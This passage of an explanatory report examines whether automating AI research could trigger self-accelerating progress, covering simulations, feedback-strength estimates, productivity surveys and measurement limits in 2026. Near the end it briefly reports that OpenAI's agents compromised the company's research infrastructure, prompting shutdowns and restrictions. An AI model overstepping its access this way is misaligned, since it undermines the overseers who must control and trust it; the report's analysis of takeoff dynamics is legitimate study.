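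In the simulation, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. With the median inputs, it drops below 1 after a bit less than two years' worth of progress, which takes under five months. At that point software is improving only about 30 percent faster than on the first day. The initial jump multiplied the pace by eight, a much larger effect than the acceleration that follows.

### What the simulation found

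Davidson and Houlden repeatedly drew the inputs at random from their ranges and recorded how much progress occurred in a short period. The table compares their results with a version without feedback or limits, where the pace increases once by the initial speed-up and then stays constant.

| Outcome | Full simulation | Initial jump only |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
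| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback barely changes the probabilities. It speeds up the runs with high returns, but diminishing returns and the approaching limit slow the others by about as much. The feedback makes short bursts much more likely, because the runs that accelerate can achieve most of the possible gains in a few months.

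Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been, and potentially more than 10 times, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. For scale, getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years, and getting from ChatGPT to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, took three more. The percentages describe draws from ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose. They warn readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

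The last part of their conclusion comes from the simulation's inputs, which never put the limits more than 16 years of progress away. No run could therefore have produced 30 years of progress, whatever the speed-up or the returns. Anyone who thinks the limits are much further away has no reason to accept that bound.

The next table shows which inputs matter most. It gives the years of progress in the fastest twelve months, calculated from their equations with one input at the bottom or top of its range and the others at their medians.

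| Input (low, median, high) | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2, 8, 32) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Returns to research (0.4, 1.2, 3.6) | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Distance to the limits in years (6, 11, 16) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The returns to research have the largest effect and are the input researchers have tried hardest to measure. With r at 3.6, the company gets almost all the way to the limit within the year, so only a more distant limit would allow more progress. With r at its median, a larger initial speed-up helps less than its size suggests. A 32-fold speed-up would bring 16 years of progress if it lasted all year, but the simulation gives about 7, because the company uses up the better improvements within months and r falls well below 1.

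Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. In one, the company spends some of its efficiency gains on shorter training runs, so that retraining doesn't delay the feedback loop. For example, if the pace of progress would have doubled after five software doublings, it doubles after six instead. This barely changed the results. The other variation addresses the worry that earlier systems will have used up the easy gains, by having AI take over research gradually over about five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent. But because this version starts earlier, they also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limit three years further away, so the higher figure doesn't show that a gradual start makes progress faster.

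### A large jump with weak feedback

The starting pace can matter more than whether r is above or below 1. The table compares two hypothetical companies, both with the simulation's median value for how much extra labor speeds up research at any one time. The first gets a 16-fold speed-up from automation but has an r of 0.9, so its progress slows down from the first day. The second gets only a twofold speed-up but has an r of 1.1, so its progress accelerates. The table shows the total years of ordinary AI progress each has made, ignoring the limits of software.

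| Time since automation | Speed-up of 16, r of 0.9 | Speed-up of 2, r of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 5 years | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| 6 years | 12.4 | 15.2 |

The second company's growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after about six years and eight months, but for the first five and a half years it is behind a company whose progress never accelerates. By the time it catches up, each has made about 12 years of progress. That is more than Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the distance to the limits, so if their median is right, the second company never takes the lead.

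So AI progress could bring drastic change without becoming self-sustaining, and hyperbolic growth could look modest for years. A government deciding how quickly it might have to react should give more weight to the first year of the table than to the shape of the curves.

### Other forecasts of speed

The AI Futures Project predicted faster progress in its forecast for *AI 2027*. It relied less on r and more on estimates of how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI help. Its median forecast was eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher, which it defined as one that exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers at a leading AI company.

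Davidson and Houlden translate those eight months into roughly six years of ordinary progress. After another five months, when AI would be superintelligent in every cognitive field, the total would be perhaps ten years of progress in 13 months. Their simulation gives about a 20 percent chance of faster progress than that. The translation relies on guesses about how much compute it takes to move up a ranking of researchers, so it shows only that *AI 2027* is towards the fast end of their range but within it.

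Other writers' estimates differ much more widely. According to Davidson and Houlden, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought in 2014 that AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, a tenfold gain is about as much progress as AI companies normally make in a year, so if Erdil and Barnett are right, even a real acceleration would achieve little more than that.

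### Growth spurts

Forethought's simulation treats software as one quantity with one distant limit, but real AI systems have many parts, and some are already close to their limits. A *kernel* (a low-level chip program) that already runs at half its maximum speed has only one doubling left. If AI agents achieved that doubling in an afternoon, progress would briefly look explosive. But the gain would equal only about three months of software progress at the pace Davidson and Houlden assume, and the agents couldn't repeat it.

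A spurt can also end because other parts of the system don't improve. In the two-process system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the compute costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose AI can improve only the second. Let s be the second process's share of the compute. A 1 percent gain in A₂ raises overall efficiency by s percent, and s shrinks as A₂ rises. Growth in overall efficiency keeps accelerating only while

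c × s > β + (1 − s)

where β is how quickly ideas for the second process get harder to find. The feedback through better AI is c, the percentage by which a 1 percent gain in overall efficiency speeds up work on that process. The final term is the cost of improving something that matters less and less.

Suppose c is 1 and β is 0.2. If the second process were the whole system, s would always be 1 and growth would accelerate forever, since 1 is greater than 0.2. If the second process instead uses 90 percent of the compute at first, the condition still holds, because 0.9 is greater than 0.3. It fails once that share has fallen to 60 percent. By then the second process is six times as efficient as it was at the start, and the whole system is four times as efficient. Further work can bring the system closer to a tenfold gain but never beyond it, because the first process still needs its original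 tenth of the compute.

During the spurt, an observer who tracked only overall efficiency would see its growth rate rise as AI improved, which meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, and that even an acceleration that later fades would be notable. Several spurts could follow one another if AI learned to improve the first process soon after it ran out of gains on the second. The length of the fast period would then depend much more on how widely AI could contribute than on how good it was at its best task.

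### When the supply of chips can grow

All of these limits apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. But better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI may also help to design and manufacture them. Growth economists studied this kind of loop before anyone focused on software. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that an economy can reinvest its output in machines but can't buy more people in the same way. If AI can replace human labor, investment can expand the labor supply too. In standard growth models where research produces ideas, doubling every input more than doubles output (increasing returns), so once investment can expand labor, reinvestment produces super-exponential growth.

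Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three loops and estimates the chance that each could sustain an acceleration by itself:

- Better software: about 50 percent
- Better chip technology: about 65 percent
- Producing more chips: about 80 percent

Chip production depends the least on new ideas, which may explain an order that looks surprising given that it is the slowest of the three. If machines could do all the work of building chip factories, twice as many factories and machines could build new ones twice as fast, and growth would be exponential. Any improvement in their design would make growth faster than exponential. These are judgments by people who expect the loops to be strong, and they concern whether progress would accelerate, not when.

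The loops can also reinforce one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for explosive growth in a network of research sectors where higher output funds more research. Software and chips may each fall short of the threshold alone but exceed it together.

The table below illustrates this with a made-up example of two sectors. Each entry gives the effect of a 1 percent rise in the quantity at the top of its column.

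| | 1% more efficient software | 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | 0.8% higher | 0.3% higher |
| Number of chips added per year | 0.4% higher | 0.7% higher |

Software has a feedback exponent of 0.8 and chips have one of 0.7, so the growth rate of either falls if the other is held fixed. But if both software and chips rise by 1 percent, the pace of software improvement rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 percent and the number of chips added per year rises by 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 percent. Because these increases exceed 1 percent, the growth rates of both software and chips rise.

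The figure of 1.1 is the table's *dominant eigenvalue*, which acts as the feedback exponent for the whole system. Growth accelerates if it is above 1. To find it, one looks for the mix of increases that raises the rates in the same proportions as the mix itself, which in this table is a mix of equal increases.

A quicker test for two sectors that each fall short of 1 is to compare the product of their shortfalls with the product of their cross effects. If the cross effects have the larger product, the sectors accelerate together. Software falls short by 0.2 and chips by 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. The cross effects, 0.3 and 0.4, multiply to 0.12, so these two sectors accelerate. If better software raised chip purchases by only 0.1 percent instead of 0.4, the cross effects would multiply to 0.03, the eigenvalue would be 0.93 and growth would slow down.

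The test also shows why a weak link to the rest of the economy can be enough when software is already near its threshold. If software's own exponent were 0.98 instead of 0.8, the product of the shortfalls would be only 0.006, and the cross effect on chips would only need to exceed 0.02. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

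An eigenvalue slightly above 1 does not necessarily mean a large acceleration. In the two-sector example, software and chips would both have to grow a thousandfold before their growth rate doubled, just as software alone would with a feedback exponent of 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes almost six years.

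The same paper applies the eigenvalue condition to five quantities: algorithmic efficiency, data, and the compute used for training, experiments and inference. The condition then requires three terms to sum to more than 1. The first represents the core software loop, the second the loop in which revenue pays for more training compute and data, and the third the loop in which revenue pays for more experiments and more AI researchers. If better AI brought in no extra money, the last two terms would be zero and only the software condition would remain. Using the full condition requires estimating five more parameters, including how much a more capable model adds to revenue or GDP.

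That last parameter is especially uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Meanwhile, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. The loop could therefore be strong for a single company while still too weak to show up in GDP. An AI company also captures only part of the value it creates, since many people would have to be paid much more than a subscription costs to give up their chatbot.

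### What limits the supply of compute

Money from better AI takes time to become working chips. A company has to earn or raise it, order the chips, and find power and a building for them, and chip makers may need new factories that take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect these loops to be slower. In a year when software delivered three years' worth of progress, compute that kept growing at its recent pace would add about half a year's worth. The economic loops affect whether an acceleration lasts a decade much more than how sharp it is in the first year.

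AI companies also pay for most of their chips with investors' money instead of revenue. This can speed up the loop, because investors may pay for chips years before the models earn enough to justify them. But if investors lost confidence, compute could grow more slowly even while AI was improving quickly.

Electricity supply and local politics are more immediate constraints. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had canceled projects worth $85 billion over three years. Restrictions on releasing new models would also weaken the loop, because companies would have less revenue to spend on chips.

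The size of the economy sets a wider limit. If OpenAI kept tripling its compute budget every year from the 2026 level, within six years it would be spending more than the annual output of the United States, about $30 trillion. Falling chip prices would let compute grow somewhat faster than spending, but they couldn't make up for spending that stopped growing. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the six-year simulation, has a forthcoming paper on how AI investment might "run out of GDP". The paper and the simulation are compatible, because investment can keep growing at such rates only if AI makes the economy grow much faster. That happens in the simulation, but the survey of executives doesn't yet show it.

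If the economy doesn't speed up in time, compute growth has to slow, and growth in algorithmic efficiency would slow with it whenever the software loop falls short of its threshold. With full automation, an r of 0.83 and compute growing by only 20 percent a year, efficiency would eventually double about every nine months. That is slower than the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimated for 2025, before any company had automated its research.

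## How strong the feedback is in 2026

AI now does enough of the research inside AI companies for economists to make a first estimate of how strong the feedback is. Cunningham and colleagues published the most explicit estimate in September 2026, concluding that the feedback is currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger. Their conclusion depends heavily on how much extra research a company gets from a slightly better model, which nobody has measured well.

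### The calibration

On fixed hardware, their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies the strength of each step around the loop:

returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research, r, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the stock of chips have each roughly tripled every year. Because staff and chips grew at about the same rate, their relative weights don't affect the estimate. They assume that the compute used to run AI researchers was still too small to change the result.

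On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the measure of capability used here, models score about 7 points higher for each tripling of training compute. This corresponds to a value of 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, assuming that tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as tripling compute does.

The paper has almost no direct evidence on how capability affects research effort, so it calculates how large the effect would have to be. Each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least about 15 percent (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

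When r is 1, the threshold is a 15 percent increase in research effort per ECI point. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, which at 15 percent per point, compounded continuously, doubles research effort. That is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At the threshold rate, the same 16 points would have made research about 12 times as productive.

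The comparison is rough because Anthropic's staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between two other models. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How far the threshold moves

Published estimates of r vary widely, and the threshold depends on r. The figures in the table below are calculated from the paper's value of 6.5 and are not the paper's own results.

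| r | Where the estimate comes from | Research gain needed per ECI point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 19% | 19-fold |
| 1 | The calibration | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli, AI software | 14% | 10-fold |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, language models | 8% | 3.7-fold |

If r is 1.89, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would already be enough. But Ho and Whitfill's estimate and Tadepalli's both leave out chips, which makes r too high for a company with fixed hardware. The calibration counts people and chips together. When Ho and Whitfill correct for fixed compute, their r falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and researchers' output would have to rise by 24 percent per point.

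The assumed growth of efficiency matters just as much. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training together, r is about 2.1 and the threshold is 7 percent, but if it grows 2.1-fold, the threshold is 23 percent. The value of 6.5 is also uncertain, because some algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs. If doubling efficiency on fixed hardware added only half as many ECI points as doubling compute, the threshold would double to about 31 percent.

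The 9 percent figure overstates the feedback because it measures what researchers produce, while research also needs chips, which AI doesn't multiply. If labor has a weight of one third in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, quadrupling researchers' output raises research effort only 1.6-fold, which lowers the figure to 3 percent per ECI point.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the effect of capability without relying on self-reported productivity. They use older research on how far a better model can replace extra inference compute, which implies that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Multiplying that figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. At 30 percent, this share would have to exceed one half for the loop to reach the 15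 percent threshold. At the lower figure, even a company that spent its whole research budget on running AI researchers would fall just short.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research compute goes to internal coding agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, but the growth figure doesn't show how large it is now. The estimate of how far better models can replace extra compute is also weak, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

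### How much more researchers produce

The most careful survey of uplift, meaning how many times more people produce with AI than without it, comes from outside the AI companies. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. Speed can rise much more than value. Someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about value, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much value as without AI.

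Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed tenfold gains in value on at least two questions. It could inspect the public output of only two, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in an earlier METR experiment had overestimated the effect of AI. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be representative.

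On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 for March 2027. That is a rise of 54 percent in the first year and an expected 25 percent in the second. These workers expected AI to keep getting more useful, but they didn't expect the gains to accelerate.

Researchers at the frontier companies report larger gains. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a poll of 130 employees on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Favaro and Clark expect that the true uplift was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated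 answers to such surveys.

Experiments would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. In METR's early-2025 experiment, AI slowed experienced developers down by about 20 percent, while they believed it had sped them up by about as much. In a later experiment, METR (2026) had trouble finding developers who would do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants left some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that probably gain the most, and METR thinks its estimate of the speedup is likely a lower bound.

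Records of finished work have the opposite bias. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that Claude Code, a coding agent, had cut the time needed for the tasks they gave it by factors of 1.5 to 13. But people choose tasks that the agent does well, including some they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long an engineer without AI would have taken to do the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8 percent of contributors' days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. METR and Epoch AI both treat their figures as upper bounds.

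### From lines of code to research

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

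Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI doesn't help with anything else, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, in a Cobb-Douglas model that gives coding and other work a weight of one half each.

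The result hardly depends on whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. Output rises 2.75- to 2.91-fold for any elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 2. If the two are strong complements, researchers shift a lot of time from coding to other work, so AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much code. If they are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

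The quality of the code affects Kwa's estimate more. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the data were sparse. Adjusting for this too lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and thinks it could be higher because AI also helps with work other than coding.

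The next table converts these uplifts into gains per ECI point, again by arithmetic over 16 points. It treats the starting uplift as zero, which overstates the gains because METR's respondents already reported some uplift in March 2025.

| Evidence | Uplift | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.4x to 2x | 2% to 4% |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code | 2.5x | 6% |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4x | 9% |
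| Needed if r is 1 | 12x | 15% |

None of the estimates reaches the threshold, even before discounting for compute, which supports the paper's conclusion better than the 9 percent figure alone. But a total over 16 points could obscure a recent increase. The condition concerns how much the *next* model adds to uplift, so a company with a small uplift that is rising fast can be closer to the threshold than one with a large uplift that is rising slowly. For example, going from 1.5 to 2 over two ECI points would be a gain of 14 percent per point, while going from 4 to 4.2 over the same two points would be a gain of 2 percent per point.

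Anthropic's figures put code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Under Kwa's square-root rule, these correspond to uplifts of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. Based on the two models in the calibration, Anthropic's ECI scores rose by roughly a point a month. At that pace, uplift grew by about 10 percent per ECI point over those six months, compared with 6 or 7 percent over the whole period. Most of the rise came in one quarter, when staff began using Mythos Preview, which may have added more than three ECI points by itself. The figures are consistent with feedback that is getting stronger, but they are too rough to show how quickly.

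### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic's assessment of its overall progress is much more modest than the results of its staff poll. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a safety and capability report released with the model, the company said its acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace of progress. It added that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment.

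Kwa argues that the two findings are compatible because progress also depends on compute. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the pace of research rises with the speed of labor to the power of 0.55 and with compute to the power of 0.45. By this rule, if researchers produce 2.8 times as much and compute is unchanged, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

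By the same rule, the fourfold uplift in the staff poll would make research 2.1 times as fast. So if Greenblatt's exponents are about right, Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains, as the company suspects. But Anthropic hasn't published how it measures the overall pace, so outsiders can't check which of the two figures is wrong.

A doubling is also a poor warning sign of self-sustaining acceleration. It could be a one-time jump, and a smaller speed-up that grows with each new model could be self-sustaining. In its review of the risk report, METR criticizes Anthropic's argument because it doesn't account for the possibility that research accelerates substantially before it is fully automated.

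### What AI does by itself

More data exist on how much of the work AI does than on how much it speeds up the work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share was below 1 percent in February. AI at least collaborates closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work is fully autonomous.

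According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. One weakness is that a Claude model graded Claude's own role. A more basic limitation is that the figure measures the share of work Claude leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since people still have to supervise.

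OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar figures for its own research organization. By mid-August, agents there were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Until June, their total running time had been less than the staff's working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown considerably.

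People still directed much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

Research judgment is harder to test. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had taken an unproductive direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another model, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the company's best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models did better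 only about 20 percent of the time. The test shows that models are improving, but not that they have better judgment than researchers.

Agents do best when the goal is fixed and easy to measure. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

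A METR study from July 2026 found a much less impressive result on a similar task. According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR compared how much further progress people and agents could make for the same money in a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with contributors suggested that each 1 percent gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labor. Agents made their first gains cheaply, but their progress flattened out after a few thousand dollars per run. The exact point where it flattened is uncertain because the agents' curve comes from a single run.

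The starting code probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic says its speed-ups depend heavily on how much room the code leaves for improvement, and contestants had already spent a long time optimizing NanoGPT. Frontier companies have also made many of the easy improvements to their own training code, so the contest is probably closer to the research that would have to sustain an acceleration.

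The NanoGPT result also bears on a feedback loop that the main calibration leaves out. Better inference algorithms let a company run more agents on the same chips, and those agents can look for further improvements in both training and inference. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could start an acceleration even if the core loop fell short. But if agents run out of useful ideas after a few thousand dollars of spending, running more of them adds little. OpenAI's rapidly growing use of agents suggests that they are valuable across many different tasks, but it doesn't show that spending more on the same task keeps producing improvements.

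### What the capability trends show

If the feedback were already strong, it might show in the capabilities of new models. Anthropic argues that AI progress is accelerating, since the length of task that models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. It cites three of its own models, each a year apart, which could complete tasks of 4 minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half in 2025, and 12 hours in 2026. That is about 22-fold growth in the first year and 8-fold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they don't show growth speeding up either.

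Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The current tasks couldn't reliably distinguish a later model with twice that horizon from one with four times that horizon.

The ECI can still rank newer models, but it combines the effects of compute and algorithms. With the calibration's value of 6.5, efficiency that triples every year adds about 7 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues put long-run growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year, which adds about 10 more. If automation doubled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so that efficiency rose ninefold a year, the ECI would rise by about 24 points a year instead of 17. But if compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year at the same time, the ECI would still rise by 17 points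 a year and would not show the acceleration in algorithms.

Recent progress can also make the feedback look stronger than it is. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concludes that it is too early to tell whether Mythos marked a change of pace. Mythos is a single data point, and it might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating. Tadepalli estimates that larger training runs also account for more than half of the growth in time horizons.

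Deliberate restrictions make recent trends even harder to interpret. In July 2026, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks and learn from the results, on its latest models intended for release. In August it put further restrictions on Astra, its newest model, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analyzed fell by 59 percent within a week. Researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. Safety measures could therefore slow progress at the frontier for a few months even if the feedback was getting stronger.

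## What measurements would tell the predictions apart

The rival views make different predictions about an AI company that automates all its research and then stops adding chips and staff. No company is likely to run that experiment, because it would fall behind competitors that kept buying chips. But researchers can use the predictions to work out what they need to measure, and how precisely.

### The rival predictions

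The most informative measurement is how the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency varies with its level. The table shows what each view predicts if compute and staff are fixed.

| View | Growth rate of efficiency | Experiments' share of research cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic growth | Keeps rising with the level of efficiency | Steady or falling |
| Exponential growth | Stays constant | Steady |
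| Labor and compute are complements | Jumps, then levels off or falls | Rises |

If labor and compute are complements, experiments become the scarce input after the initial jump, and the company spends a growing share of its budget on them. Efficiency data alone could easily mislead an observer, because the start of the jump looks like hyperbolic growth and a later period with a level growth rate looks like steady exponential growth. The share of the budget spent on experiments helps to tell these cases apart.

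### Why the first years would not settle it

Suppose that efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over all the research. If experiments don't limit progress, efficiency after t years is

A(t) = [1 − (λ − β) × 1.10 × t]^(−1/(λ − β))

where 1.10 is the natural logarithm of 3, λ is the duplication parameter and β is the idea-difficulty parameter. When λ equals β, efficiency is simply 3^t. The table compares three cases that differ only slightly in λ − β.

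| Years | λ − β = 0.1 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2x | 3.0x | 2.8x |
| 2 | 12x | 9x | 7.3x |
| 3 | 54x | 27x | 17x |
| 4 | 330x | 81x | 38x |
| 5 | 2,900x | 243x | 80x |

The first curve has an asymptote at 9.1 years. After one year, though, it is only 7 percent above the exponential.

Current measurements are far less precise than that. The best-known estimate of pretraining efficiency, based on 231 language models, is that the compute requirement halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95 percent interval). That is equivalent to efficiency growing 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. Growth on the accelerating curve stays within that range until the fifth year, and growth on the slowing curve until the ninth.

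Some of this error would be the same every year. For example, researchers who misjudge how much extra compute improves capability would get every year's growth wrong in the same direction, but could still see whether it was rising. Errors that vary from one measurement to the next are a bigger problem. Suppose researchers measure efficiency at the start, middle and end of a period, with a typical random error of a factor of 1.5 each time. Growth in the two halves would have to differ by a factor of about seven to show a bend with reasonable confidence. That would take about five and a half years on the accelerating curve and more than thirteen on the slowing one. With errors of only 10 percent, it would take a little over three years and about five years, respectively.

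A couple of years of data could rule out a sharp acceleration, long before anyone could tell a gentle one from steady growth. The September 2026 paper with 22 authors uses values that put λ − β at 0.39. With the same starting rate, efficiency would then rise 4.2-fold in one year and almost 150-fold in two, compared with ninefold in two years under exponential growth.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, gains compound from one generation of AI to the next. Just above 1, they compound so slowly that this looks like an ordinary speed-up. A lab with enough people and chips can also make fast progress with a number below 1. Burtsev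 therefore wants the number estimated from several successive development cycles instead of from the slope of a benchmark trend.

Cycle length also limits how soon compounding can become visible. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 1.2 and better AI takes six months to feed back into research, a small lead over the previous path takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the lab does in each cycle.

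Forecasts of a speed-up by a fixed date have a related weakness, because their outcome wouldn't show which growth model is right. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. On the accelerating curve above, the growth rate takes about six years to triple, so hyperbolic growth that began in 2026 could miss the deadline, while a one-time jump or a surge in chip purchases could meet it. The forecasts are still useful for judging how soon AI progress might speed up.

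### Other reasons for a trend to bend

Growing compute is the most obvious confounder. Larger training runs improve models even if nobody finds a better algorithm, and they can also make models look more efficient to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A measured gain in inference efficiency may therefore partly reflect greater training compute, which a company with a fixed supply of chips couldn't keep increasing.

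A surge in inference compute for research, like the recent hundredfold rise in coding agents' share at OpenAI, can also be mistaken for stronger feedback. Moving chips to such agents can give a company a one-time burst of progress.

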